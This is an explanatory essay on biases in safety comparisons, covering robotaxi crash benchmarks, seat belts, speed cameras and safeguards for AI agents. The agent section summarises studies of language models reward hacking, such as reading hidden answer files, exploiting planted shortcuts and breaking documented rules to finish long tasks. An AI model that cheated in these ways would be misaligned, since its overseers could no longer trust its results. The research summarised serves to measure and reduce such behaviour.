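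Slow city streets can have many crashes per mile because of their junctions and parked cars, so Waymo's roads were not necessarily easier. The size and direction of the error depend on the missing human mileage. Suppose, hypothetically, that Waymo drove half its miles on slow streets and that 10% of human crashes happened there. If people drove 5% of their miles on those streets, they would have had about 6.0 crashes per million miles on Waymo's mix of roads, and Waymo's rate would be 79% lower. If they drove 20% of their miles there, the human figure would be 3.3 and the reduction 61%. In this example, the human figure would stay above Waymo's rate whatever that share was, because the faster half of Waymo's miles alone would contribute at least 1.8.

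Comparing crashes by lighting has the same problem. Darkness was recorded in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human drivers' crashes, which could mean that Waymo drives worse at night or that it drives more at night.

Empty cars affect the injury comparison, because a human-driven car always has somebody in it and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people in the Waymo car. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 74%. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may differ from trips without them in route, time of day and speed.

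Empty cars have a larger effect when injury rates are calculated per crash instead of per mile. Jang looked at crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, for all operators of driverless cars. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

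Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. For a city that wants to know how many people get hurt, an empty car is a benefit because it has no occupants to injure, though Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could offset that benefit. But counting empty cars understates how dangerous a ride is for a passenger.

### Benchmarks for the streets and hours a fleet drives

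A metropolitan area is a broad unit for comparing robotaxi and human crash rates. The San Francisco benchmark in the IIHS study includes Oakland and other nearby places, although Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco County. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) had already given separate human rates for the counties where Waymo operated. But a fleet may still drive more in the busy or quiet parts of a county than human drivers do.

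Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided three counties into map cells averaging about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell s, they calculated the human crash rate λₛ from police reports and traffic estimates for non-freeway roads. They then weighted these rates by mₛ, the miles that Waymo drove in the cell:

Dynamic benchmark = Σ mₛλₛ / Σ mₛ

The numerator is the expected number of crashes, calculated by indirect standardisation with map cells in place of cities. The benchmark is "dynamic" because its weights change as the fleet moves into new areas. In data from 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024, the adjustment mostly raised the human rate. Each number in the next table is the adjusted human rate divided by the unadjusted one.

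| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any reported injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

In San Francisco, the rate for police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. Waymo's cars spent more of their time in commercial districts and on routes between dense areas, where people crash more often. Comparing their crash rate with the county average would therefore have made Waymo look worse than it was. The figures for deaths are too uncertain to show a difference in any of the three counties.

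These numbers also help to explain the weak San Francisco result in the IIHS study. At the metropolitan area's rate of 2.40, human drivers would have had 38 crashes over Waymo's 16 million miles, so the 25 observed are 35% fewer. At the county rate of 5.86, they would have had 94 crashes, and at the adjusted rate of 8.08 about 130, so the reduction would be 73% or 81%. The substitution is rough, because Chen and colleagues used crashes from 2022 and counted only passenger vehicles, and the two teams handled incomplete Californian records differently. Their unadjusted human rates for Phoenix in 2022 nearly agree, however, at 4.21 and 4.31. The choice of area within one region affects the result far more here than the mix of four cities did.

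All the researchers on the dynamic benchmark worked for Waymo, and their adjustment favours the company. Outsiders can repeat the calculation because it uses public crash records and Waymo now publishes its mileage by cell. However, the public traffic data for individual roads omit many local streets, so in a cell where people drive mostly on such streets, the calculation would understate human mileage and overstate the human crash rate. If Waymo drove disproportionately in those cells, the adjusted benchmark would be too high. Larger cells would reduce errors in locating crashes and traffic, but they would also hide real differences between neighbourhoods.

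Chen and colleagues adjusted separately for time of day in San Francisco, using human crash and traffic data from 2016. The last column compares the crash rate in each period with the average for the whole day.

| Period | Share of Waymo miles | Share of human miles | Relative rate of police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
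| 9 am to 3:30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm to 6:30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's miles gives about 1.08, in line with the 7% increase the researchers report. The adjustment raised the rate for airbag crashes by 16% and lowered the rate for fatal crashes by 2%, though the latter figure is uncertain. Waymo drove 46% of its miles between 6:30 p.m. and 6 a.m., compared with 27% for people. The areas and years do not match exactly, but this difference is large enough to explain why more of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark.

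The adjustments for place and hour cannot simply be multiplied together, because busy nightlife districts may account for part of both. The public traffic data do not break down mileage by place and hour combined.

### Shared rules and freeway rates

Many such choices can change the answer, so researchers from companies, insurers and universities wrote the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a list of good practices for studies of past crashes. Its authors include Teoh, Kidd and several Waymo employees. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the main issues it covers, differences in exposure, differences in crash severity and reporting, and whether other researchers can reproduce the result.

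One rule in the checklist is that human and robotaxi crash rates should use the same unit. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, or one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Robotaxi studies normally use the second rate, because they record how often a car in the fleet is involved in a crash. Using the first rate for human drivers would halve their apparent crash rate. The error is common because official statistics often count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

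The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles between crashes, the format Tesla uses in its reports. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles between crashes looks like the same improvement as going from 750,000 to 1 million, but the first cuts the crash rate by 50% and the second by 25%.

Following the checklist makes such choices visible, and a reader can then see which ones favour the automated cars.

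As operators prepared to carry passengers on freeways, Scanlon and colleagues calculated human benchmarks for freeway driving from 2023 data in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. The rate of crashes with a reported injury ranged from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta. A hypothetical fleet with 1.2 such crashes per million freeway miles would have a rate 50% below the human benchmark in Atlanta but 71% above the one in Phoenix. A fleet's freeway crash rate should therefore be compared with the human rate on freeways in the same city.

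### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo compares its own crashes with human benchmarks on a public website. The edition with data through June 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. The human rates are adjusted for map cells but not for time of day.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than people would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. The first figure compares about 3 crashes with 58 expected, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the results by city are:

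| City | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. People in San Francisco appear to have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as people in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are close. Waymo's cars may avoid most of the crashes that make San Francisco dangerous for people. Or some of the difference between the human benchmarks may come from how police record crashes or how agencies estimate traffic. The IIHS study instead found slightly more human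 injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in the wider San Francisco area.

San Francisco accounts for just over half of the expected injury crashes, so any error in its benchmark has a large effect on the total. Across the other four cities, the reduction is about 73%.

Waymo also raises the police-recorded rate in its injury benchmark to correct for unreported crashes, which the federal safety agency estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, a news article from September 2026, suggests that robotaxis are probably even safer than these figures because so many human crashes are missing from police records. But the injury figure already includes an estimate of those crashes, so this reasoning counts them twice. Removing the correction would lower the reduction from 82% to about 74%, and removing San Francisco as well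 would lower it to about 60%. Waymo's injury rate would still be below the benchmark after both changes, though neither accounts for differences in speed or weather.

Waymo accepts that empty cars contribute to its low injury rate, but argues that they do not explain most of it. Its injury count includes people outside the Waymo car. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the seats, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes, which is good evidence that empty cars are not the main explanation.

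### Average or attentive drivers

All these benchmarks include drivers who were drunk, tired, speeding or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend including them because that is how people actually drive, but note that a crash rate below the human average does not make a robotaxi "safe". An alternative is to compare the cars with a person driving well.

Goodall (2021), as summarised by Scanlon and colleagues, estimated that model drivers, defined as sober, rested, attentive and cautious, crash at two-thirds the rate of the whole population. Applying that ratio to the IIHS data would lower the expected number of crashes from 192 to 128, and Waymo's 64 would be 50% fewer than expected. The two-thirds figure comes from national data on all kinds of roads and may not hold for city streets, but a benchmark of good drivers would reduce Waymo's advantage without eliminating it.

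A better estimate is difficult mainly because nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover without crashing, although police reports often record whether a driver in a crash was drunk. Waymo uses simulation instead. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a test that compares the company's software with a computer model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. Both face the same situations, so differences in exposure disappear. But Waymo chooses the situations and the model driver's settings, including how quickly it responds, and those settings determine how hard the test is to pass.

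Professional drivers are another possible comparison, since robotaxis compete with taxis and ride-hailing services. Cruise, a former robotaxi operator, compared its cars with ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using an estimate that those drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles. That is about 65 crashes per million miles, or 27 times the police-reported rate in the IIHS study, mostly because it includes minor contacts. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, objected that several choices behind the estimate made ride-hail driving look more dangerous than it was. For example, the researchers who made the estimate had high confidence in a rate for a small part of the city, but used a different, higher rate for the whole city.

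The age of the cars also matters, because newer vehicles have better safety equipment. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's liability claims with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars. Compared with the overall population, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference between Waymo and the overall population.

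An average-driver benchmark is reasonable for estimating what would happen if robotaxis replaced a representative sample of local driving. However, they may replace a different mix of trips, since a passenger might otherwise have driven home drunk, taken a taxi with a sober driver or ridden a bus. The effect on a city's crashes depends on which trips robotaxis displace and how many extra miles they drive empty, and a comparison of crash rates per mile includes neither. For a regulator deciding whether a robotaxi drives competently, the attentive driver is the more useful standard, because a company should not get credit for outperforming people who should not be driving.

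### From first sites to later ones

A fair comparison in the first cities may still poorly predict results in the next ones. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studied this problem in an American programme that sent households reports on their energy use to encourage them to save electricity. The programme ran as 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Random assignment made each site's estimate trustworthy, but predictions from detailed data on the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had been more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also tended to start with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save.

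Waymo also chose where to begin. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, where people crash less often than in the rest of the city. According to Chen and colleagues, San Francisco's adjusted human benchmark was at first below the unadjusted one, and rose above it as the service spread to the busier north-east. In Arizona, the first fleet drove only in the suburb of Chandler, where the adjustment was close to zero. The later fleet also served central Phoenix, and its benchmark rose by 14%.

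A dynamic benchmark corrects for this change in human risk, but not for a change in how much safer Waymo is than people, which is the kind of change Allcott found in the effect of the energy reports. Early evidence on whether Waymo's advantage holds in newer cities is favourable. Austin and Atlanta joined the service after Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and their reductions in injury crashes, 84% and 87%, are larger than those in Phoenix and Los Angeles. But Waymo has driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, and both results depend on high human benchmarks.

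The five cities are also too different from some later destinations to settle the matter. According to Waymo, none has appreciable snowfall, so neither the company's crash record nor the human benchmark covers driving on snow. Cars in the earlier service areas stopped operating when fog, rain or blowing sand exceeded set limits. Such weather was rare there, but where it is common, Waymo would have to suspend service more often or drive in conditions that its present record hardly covers.

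## Safeguards applied to some users, tasks and periods

The hypothetical company in the first section switched its safeguard on mostly for routine tasks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, found a similar pattern in how people supervise real agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 sampled tool calls, which are single actions an agent takes through software, such as editing a file or sending an email. Claude labelled each call from its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible.

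People were less involved in more complex tasks. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

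A gap of this size can make human involvement appear to prevent incidents even if it has no effect. Suppose half of all tool calls are for simple tasks, with 1 incident per 1,000 calls, and half are for complex tasks, with 10 per 1,000, whether or not a person is involved. Calls with a person involved would have 4.9 incidents per 1,000 and the others 7.5, so human involvement would appear to prevent 34% of incidents.

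### What Claude's labels can show

Using a model to label the calls lets Anthropic compare groups across nearly a million actions that, for privacy reasons, its researchers cannot inspect. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the 87% and 67% as upper bounds. The gap between them is more reliable, because it would disappear only if about 23% of the detections on simple tasks were false and none of those on complex tasks were. Claude can also miss oversight, since a customer may review an agent's work in a separate system.

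The labels can show which actions get a safeguard but not whether it works, because they do not record whether any harm followed. They also do not separate real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of actions appear to have been security evaluations. The headline figures do not show how safeguards and irreversible actions overlap, so the 20% of calls without a visible safeguard could include all of the irreversible ones or none of them.

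Even a correct label of human involvement covers very different kinds of supervision. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long tasks that required breaking a documented rule to complete. Making the models persist until a task was done raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the simulated user was silent, agreed with everything or expressed trust. It returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. Putting all these users in one category would average an effective safeguard with several ineffective ones.

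### Whether agents misbehave more on harder tasks

Uneven oversight confounds a comparison only if harder tasks also cause more incidents. Most of the recent evidence on this concerns reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as reading a hidden answer file.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) isolates the effect of difficulty by pairing a standard version of each task with a hard one. The hard version has the same interface and shortcuts but takes more work to complete without cheating, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Two models that almost never cheated on the standard versions had cheating rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on the hard ones. Cheating rates increased more for models that cheated more often on the standard versions.

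In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three puzzle games so that software could detect cheating without a human or model judge. They set five levels of difficulty, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, and ran each of five models ten times at each level of each game. In most combinations of model and game, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. Ten runs give only a rough rate for one model at one level of one game (3 out of 10 is compatible with anything from 7% to 65%), so the consistency across games is stronger evidence than any single rate. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under that kind of pressure.

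Evidence from longer programming work is less clear. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), eight models each attempted twenty coding tasks three times, and more of the models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. However, the researchers inferred difficulty from how much the scores varied, and one of the patterns they flagged was probably ordinary engineering rather than cheating.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that ranged from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. An honest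 agent that builds a large program badly would produce the same gap, so this result is weak evidence of misbehaviour. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were ordinary mistakes.

One possible mechanism is that models cheat when their work is going wrong. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger in three models as failures accumulated. On hard or impossible coding tasks, the pattern rose over the turns before a model cheated, and weakening it moderately reduced cheating in one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was no stronger in runs with cheating than in runs that failed honestly, so it may reflect failure more than the decision to cheat.

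Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to do harm, even if no single step becomes riskier. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to provoke unsafe behaviour in the same 180 scenarios, first with a limit of four turns and then with a limit of ten. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. If every turn had carried the same risk and all runs had used their full allowance, about 76% would have been unsafe under the longer limit. Risk per turn therefore apparently fell, even though risk per scenario rose. Failures that build up over many steps increased most clearly, from 62.9% to 80.0%, while changes in other categories were smaller or inconsistent.

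*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports some contrary results from seven agents that did machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Cheating became less common as the data sets grew. It was also least common (16.3%, compared with 82.5% on the worst task) on the task whose data contained no real pattern, where an honest agent could do no better than chance. This figure is low partly because of the scoring rule. Agents often read the hidden answers in that task, but the judges counted this as cheating only if the submitted solution used them.

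Very long tasks can also make an agent less capable of harm. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that performance on both harmless and harmful tasks could fall by more than 50% when an agent had to keep track of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. Refusals of harmful requests changed inconsistently. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of how violations develop step by step, found sharp points of no return in some kinds of task but not in others.

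AI systems seem to cheat more on harder coding and puzzle tasks, and the paired and graded tests are good evidence of this. But none of these studies supports a general multiplier like the factor of ten in the hypothetical examples, and cheating on a test is a different kind of incident from deleting a customer's files. A company would have to measure incident rates by difficulty in its own records to know the size of the bias, or even its direction.

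### Safeguards aimed at risky actions

The direction of the bias reverses when a safeguard is applied mainly to dangerous work, as in the coding tool Cursor. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a classifier, a small model that reviews an agent's action before it runs. Many commands bypass it because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. The classifier reviews only a small share of actions, mostly those that need judgement in context, and blocks about 4% of those it reviews. After a block, the agent receives an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

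Comparing incidents among reviewed and unreviewed actions would understate this classifier's benefit, because the unreviewed actions include commands that Cursor already considered safe or had contained. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the signs that a case is dangerous are also the reason for treating it. The same problem explains why the aspirin patients in the first section died more often, and it also arises when companies route difficult requests to a stronger model.

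Suppose a hypothetical safeguard halves the risk of every task but covers mostly hard work:

| Hypothetical tasks | Share that are easy | Incidents per 1,000 easy tasks | Incidents per 1,000 hard tasks | Overall rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 4.55 |
| Unguarded | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |

The rate ratio is 2.4, so a safeguard that prevents half of incidents seems to more than double them. In the formula from the first section, the effect of the safeguard is 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) + 0.9 × (5 − 10) = −4.55 per 1,000. The effect of the mix is (0.1 − 0.9) × 1 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 = +7.2, which leaves a gap of +2.65. With this allocation, a safeguard would have to prevent more than 79% of incidents before the overall guarded rate fell below the unguarded rate. A manager who looked only at the overall rates might remove the safeguard, which would double incidents on the guarded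 tasks.

Standardisation recovers the true effect. If the guarded tasks had the same mix as the unguarded ones, their rate would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 per 1,000, half the unguarded rate of 1.9. This works only if the company recorded the signs of danger that determined which tasks were guarded. Cursor's classifier, for example, classifies each action partly by what the user asked for, and a broad label such as "hard" would leave out much of that information.

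Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on labelled actions instead of comparing incident rates. They took about 12 hours of internal developer sessions, removed duplicates and labelled 6,122 actions, then added invented dangerous cases because the worst ones are rare in normal use. This kind of test measures whether the classifier recognises danger in the actions it receives, but it cannot measure how much harm comes from actions that bypass it.

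### Which users accept a safeguard

If people can choose whether to use a safeguard, the careful ones may be the first to adopt it. Leonard Evans called this selective recruitment in his work on seat belts. His paper *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991) combines seven estimates of how often belted and unbelted drivers were involved in crashes. Four came from photographs of drivers on Michigan roads, which researchers linked through number plates to crash and traffic-violation records. Another compared the number of pedestrians killed by belted and unbelted drivers, which is a useful measure of how people drive because a driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians. Unbelted drivers had crash involvement rates 28% to 86% higher, with an average of 53%.

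A simple comparison of death rates would attribute the effect of this difference in driving to the belt. Evans calculates that wearing a belt cuts a driver's risk of death by 41%, leaving 0.59 of the original risk. Dividing 0.59 by 1.53 gives 0.39, so belted drivers would appear to be 61% safer even if their crashes were just as severe as those of unbelted drivers. Differences in crash severity can also distort the comparison, and *Safety-belt effectiveness* (1996) warns of large biases in data that do not measure severity.

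Selective recruitment also affects what happens when more people adopt the safeguard. Suppose belt use rises from a share u₀ of drivers to u₁, and a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by E. If all drivers crashed equally often, deaths would fall by

F = E(u₁ − u₀) / (1 − Eu₀)

Evans instead ranked drivers from the most to the least willing to wear a belt and assumed that crash risk rises along that ranking. His formula can be written as

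F = E[G(u₁) − G(u₀)] / [G(1) − E × G(u₀)], where G(u) = u + 0.469u³

G(u) is the combined crash risk of the most willing share u of drivers. The 0.469 makes the result match the 53% difference. Under this formula, the most willing 20% of drivers account for 14% of the crash risk, and the least willing 10% account for 15%.

*Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use* (Evans, 1987) found that selective recruitment could raise or lower the predicted fall in deaths, but never by more than 5.3 percentage points. American belt laws typically raised use from about 20% to 40%. For that increase, the simple formula predicts an 8.9% fall in deaths among the drivers covered, and Evans's formula predicts 6.7%, because the new wearers are still relatively safe drivers. When use rises from 40% to 90%, roughly as it did under the British law of 1983, Evans's formula predicts a 25.8%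 fall and the simple one predicts 24.5%, because the riskier drivers have now started wearing belts. The correction is therefore modest for a law that covers everyone, even though comparing wearers with non-wearers produces a large bias.

Later evidence supports Evans's account. *Reconsidering the effects of seat belt laws and their enforcement status* used American data on observed and self-reported belt use and found strong evidence of selective recruitment. It also found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated how much the laws raised belt use, which would help to explain why deaths fell only modestly.

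New users of coding agents can be more likely than experienced users to have a safeguard on, because it is often the default. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to replace step-by-step approval with monitoring, so a study that counted only approvals would record their sessions as less supervised.

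The figures may partly reflect who keeps using the tool. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 Claude Code sessions must have averaged at least about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Users also differ in how well their sessions go. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, not their experience with the tool. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Verified success means there was evidence of success, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and other users 5% to 7%. These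 comparisons control for the type of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and the user's broad occupation.

The controls are good, but Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A smooth session could make its user look more expert, so some of the difference in success may result from how Claude judged expertise.

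Neither study measured accidents, so it is uncertain which way a comparison of approved and unapproved work would be biased. If new users, who are the people who leave step-by-step approval on, have more accidents on the same tasks, approval will look less effective than it is. If experienced users attempt riskier work, it will look more effective than it is. The comparison also depends on whether incidents are counted per action or per prompt, because a novice's prompt typically sets off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. With the same hypothetical risk of 1 incident per 10,000 actions, novices would have 0.5 incidents per 1,000 prompts and experts 1.2.

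### Safeguards added after a run of incidents

Companies also add safeguards after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, added monitoring of the agent's whole sequence of actions and then restored limited access.

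When a company applies a safeguard after an unusually bad period, a before-and-after comparison will tend to show fewer incidents even if the safeguard does nothing, because such a period is often partly bad luck. Suppose that 400 teams each average 4 incidents a month. By chance, about 20 of them will have 8 or more in a given month, with an average of 8.7. If the company gives those teams a useless safeguard, they can expect about 4 incidents each the next month, an apparent reduction of 54%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

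Road engineers know the problem well, since authorities tend to install speed cameras where many crashes have just happened. In *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, Hauer, Harwood and colleagues explain how to correct for it by combining the number of crashes at a site with the number that a statistical model predicts for similar sites. They write that the method matters whenever a site's accident history is connected with the reason for studying the site.

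Maher (2013), in *Statistical Advice*, a report for the Scottish camera programme, gives the formula and a worked example. If X is the observed number of crashes before the camera and μ is the predicted number, the corrected number m is

m = αμ + (1 − α)X, where α = 1 / (1 + μ/K)

K measures how closely the true averages of similar sites cluster around the prediction. The more alike the sites are, the higher K is and the more weight the prediction gets relative to the site's own record, because an unusual count is then more likely to be chance. The formula follows from assuming that crashes at each site vary randomly around a true average (a Poisson distribution) and that those averages follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape K.

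Maher's example is a rural site with 8 injury crashes in the three years before a camera and 10 in the eight years after. The model predicts 6.12 crashes for the first period, and K is 1.92, so α is 0.24 and m is 0.24 × 6.12 + 0.76 × 8 = 7.55. Given the falling number of crashes across Scotland and the different lengths of the two periods, Maher expected 2.19 times as many crashes in the later one.

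| Corrections applied to Maher's example | Crashes expected without the camera | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period only | 21.3 | 53% |
| Length and national trend | 17.5 | 43% |
| Length, trend and regression to the mean | 16.5 | 39.5% |

Regression to the mean makes little difference here because the site's record was close to the prediction. It made a large difference in Britain's national evaluation, *The national safety camera programme*, by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, which covered 38 areas over four years. Local Transport Today's *Cameras 'do save lives'* (2010) gives the evaluation's main result as 42% fewer people killed or seriously injured, and adds that the researchers conceded that a statistical artefact contributed to this. When Maher and a colleague applied the empirical Bayes method to a subset of the sites, the estimated reduction in deaths and serious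 injuries went from 50% to 19%. For fatal and serious collisions, they attributed 10 points of a 54% fall to the national trend, 34 to regression to the mean and 10 to the cameras.

Speed cameras still appear useful after the correction. *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) found 22% fewer injury crashes near 223 Norwegian cameras, and Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) attributes a 36% reduction in casualties to mobile cameras in North Yorkshire and York. Both studies used the empirical Bayes method and allowed for trends.

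A simpler remedy is to leave out the period that prompted the decision. Maher cites a study of 906 sites where road safety work began at least six months after the site was chosen. The work seemed to cut accidents by 43% compared with the period used to choose the sites, but by only 23% compared with the delay period. An AI company could do the same if it recorded incidents between approving a safeguard and turning it on, though it may not want to wait when the incidents are serious.

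To use the empirical Bayes method, the company needs incident rates from similar deployments and an estimate of how much those deployments differ. Suppose a deployment has 12 incidents in one month, gets a safeguard and has 6 the next month. Similar deployments with the same number of tasks and no safeguard average 4 incidents in each month.

| Hypothetical comparison | Incidents expected without the safeguard | Apparent effect |
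|---|---|---|
| Same deployment, month before | 12 | 50% fewer |
| Similar deployments, same month | 4 | 50% more |
| Empirical Bayes, deployments differ widely (K = 2) | 9.3 | 36% fewer |
| Empirical Bayes, deployments nearly alike (K = 20) | 5.3 | 12.5% more |

Comparing the 6 incidents with the previous month's count makes the safeguard look very effective, because of regression to the mean, while comparing them with other deployments makes it look harmful, because of confounding by indication. The corrected estimates lie between these extremes but differ on whether the safeguard helped. The company would need records from many deployments to estimate K, and even then, one month's count from a single deployment would be too small to show whether the safeguard worked.

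The correction also assumes that nothing else changed when the safeguard was added. If the company switched to a new model that same month, either change could have caused the fall in incidents. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish tests of each model with and without its safeguards, and found that most reported only one of the two. Publishing both would help to distinguish the model's effect from the safeguard's. Withholding the safeguard from a random share of deployments would distinguish them in ordinary use.

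## Hard cases passed to people or other systems

In the comparisons so far, people decided where to use an AI system or a safeguard. An AI system can also do some of the selecting itself through deferral, which means handling the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to a person or another system.

Suppose an AI screening system decides the easiest 90% of cases and passes the rest to people. The AI gets 1% of its cases wrong, and the people get 10% of theirs wrong. When people handled every case, they also got 1% of the easy ones wrong, so the overall error rate was 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% both before and after the AI was introduced. The AI's error rate is a tenth of the people's because its cases are easier, and using it saves work without making the screening more accurate.

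Coverage is the share of cases that the AI keeps, here 90%, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases, here 1%. With c for coverage, the error rate of the whole system is

c × selective risk + (1 − c) × error rate on the deferred cases

A developer can lower selective risk just by deferring more cases. Suppose the AI in the example keeps two groups of cases. On the first, which makes up 60% of all cases, the AI and people both err 0.5% of the time. On the second, which makes up another 30%, both err 2% of the time. On the hardest 10%, which are passed to people, people err 10% of the time and the AI would err 20% of the time.

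| Coverage (hypothetical) | Selective risk | People's error rate on deferred cases | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.9% | – | 2.9% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 0.5% | 4% | 1.9% |
| 0% | – | 1.9% | 1.9% |

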